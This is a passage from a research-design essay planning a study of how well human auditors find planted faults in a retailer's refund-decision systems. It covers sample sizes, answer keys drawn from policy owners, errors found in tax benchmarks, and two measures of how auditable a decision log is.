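n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97.

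The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The 0.5 is the average of the two detection rates. Three groups need 291 auditors. At two hours each and $100 an hour, their time would cost $58,200.

That number is a minimum. Three systems allow three pairwise comparisons, and correcting for multiple comparisons raises the requirement to about 130 per group. If the true rates are 60% and 50%, each group needs about 388 even without the correction.

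Splitting each group of 97 auditors across the four kinds of fault would leave only about 24 for each kind. That is enough for an overall comparison but too few to conclude much about a single kind, such as missing exceptions. Comparing the groups separately on each kind would take 4 × 3 × 97 = 1,164 auditors. Giving every auditor all four faults would require fewer, but anyone who found the first would look harder for the rest.

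Recruitment could be the biggest obstacle. Janssen and colleagues couldn't find enough officials at the Dutch immigration service, so they recruited master's students instead. If a study can recruit only 291 auditors, it should probably plant only wrong rules, because reading the rules should help most with those faults.

### Who decides the correct answers

The correct answers must come from the people responsible for the policy. An answer key made from the encoded rules, like SARA's, would repeat any errors in those rules. It would then count an auditor's correct objection to the refusal on day 30 as a false alarm. Labels that a hidden program computes, like those in Han, Kang and colleagues' test of a business assistant, carry the same risk.

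Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found such an error in a published tax benchmark. On one line of a tax form, people must subtract one amount from another and enter zero if the result is negative. The program used to produce the answer key did not replace negative results with zero. In one case it calculated 7,102 − 8,192 = −1,090 and carried the negative number forward, so the key listed a refund of $387 for someone who should have owed $703. Running the program again would have produced the same wrong answers. Correcting the step changed 27 of the 300 answers.

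A correct final answer doesn't prove that the rules behind it are correct. In another benchmark, Xiao and Cai found a program that counted a taxpayer's dependent father twice and left out the taxpayer's own exemption. Each exemption was worth $2,000, so the total was still correct at $4,000 and the program passed.

Several of the retailer's managers should therefore decide each case independently, using the written policy and the true facts, without seeing any system's answer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) found that, in two policy areas, a majority vote of three human reviewers scored 3.4 and 2.7 points higher on F1 than a single reviewer.

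A vote among human judges can't establish the correct answer when the policy leaves it open. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), three people used written policies to judge 40 approval requests and agreed on a final answer for each. The policy didn't directly decide 35 of them, so the answer treated as correct in those cases was a consensus on a close call.

In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) propose a scale for such cases, based on moderation decisions at Reddit, where they work. A decision is robustly defensible if a rule clearly authorises it, plausibly defensible if the rules are ambiguous but could support it, and indefensible if no rule does. In one sample, a model disagreed with the human moderators on 6,760 decisions, but only 19.4% of the model's answers were indefensible. A language model made these judgements, so the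 percentage is uncertain, but the scale is still useful. The judging model found fewer ambiguous decisions when it read more detailed versions of the same rules. The retailer's managers should therefore write down any clarifications to the rules before the study and give them to every group.

The managers would then sort the cases into those where the policy requires a refund, those where it requires a refusal, and those where it allows either. The researchers would plant faults only where the policy requires one answer. An auditor's objection to a decision where the policy allows either would count as neither a detection nor a false alarm. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* shows why this sorting matters. Its first three families of AI auditors all missed 57 defects, and two language models judged that 44 of these concerned behaviour the specification did not determine.

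Using only cases that the policy settles makes the scoring fair, but it excludes the close calls about hardship, where an encoded rule may mislead people most. The researchers could separately score how often auditors recognise that the policy doesn't settle a case.

The managers' answers also can't show that a policy is lawful. The department behind Robodebt would have told any researcher that income averaging was correct. An independent lawyer should check the policy before anyone uses it as the standard.

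### Two measures of the log

Nian and colleagues define two measures that this study could use. The first is the share of policies that a reviewer can decide from the log:

share decidable = policies with a verdict of "comply" or "violate" / all policies.

Suppose the retailer has four requirements: a 30-day deadline, an unused item, no more than one hardship refund a year, and a manager's approval for refunds above $200. If the log lacks delivery dates and approvals, a reviewer can check only two of the four, or 50%. Adding delivery dates raises this to 75%.

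The second measure is the delay between a violation and the earliest time someone could prove it from the log. If the shop pays a customer a second hardship refund on 4 May but does not log the first one until 31 May, the delay is 27 days. If an auditor notices the violation on 12 June, the extra 12 days reflect the auditor's work, not the quality of the log.

Both measures cover only rules that a machine can check, such as the deadline, and exclude rules such as "refund in cases of genuine hardship". A company could improve its share by leaving difficult policies off the list. The delay is undefined when nobody detects a violation, so a log that hides every violation would produce no long delays. The two figures should therefore be reported together, along with the list of policies.

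These measures also depend more on the log than on the system that decides. A language model with a complete log could score 100%, while R1 to R3 could not if their log had no delivery dates. The researchers should first measure the log that each system produces by default, then fill in missing fields so that every auditor has the same evidence. Nian and colleagues have not yet tested their measures in a complete audit. They note that this would require a system with known violations, and the planted faults would provide those.

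### Which results would count

The case for explicit constraints would be much stronger if auditors found more wrong rules and missing exceptions with explicit constraints than with either learned model, without raising more false alarms. It would be stronger still if they also diagnosed and repaired the errors better. If they only caught more decisions that depart from their rule, the support would be weak, because a program can find those by running the rules again.

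If auditors did equally well with the scorecard and the encoded rules but worse with the language model, that would support Rudin's view that readability matters most. An organisation could then choose between the scorecard and the rules based on cost and how well each follows the policy. Equal results for all three would support Cen and Alur's view that auditors often don't need to see inside a system, especially if most auditors found the faults by submitting test cases.

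Explicit constraints could also do worse. If auditors who were given the derivation failed to notice more of the missing exceptions than auditors who weren't, that would suggest that a clear chain of reasoning distracts people from what it omits.

A small difference in detection rates would be hard to interpret. With 97 auditors per group, the 95% interval on the difference is about 14 percentage points either way, so even identical rates wouldn't show that the systems are equally easy to audit. Before the study, the researchers should state how large a difference would matter in practice. If a 10-point difference would matter, they need more auditors. They would also have to repeat the experiment with another policy, because a result from refunds might not hold for tax or welfare, where the rules are longer and a mistake does people more harm.
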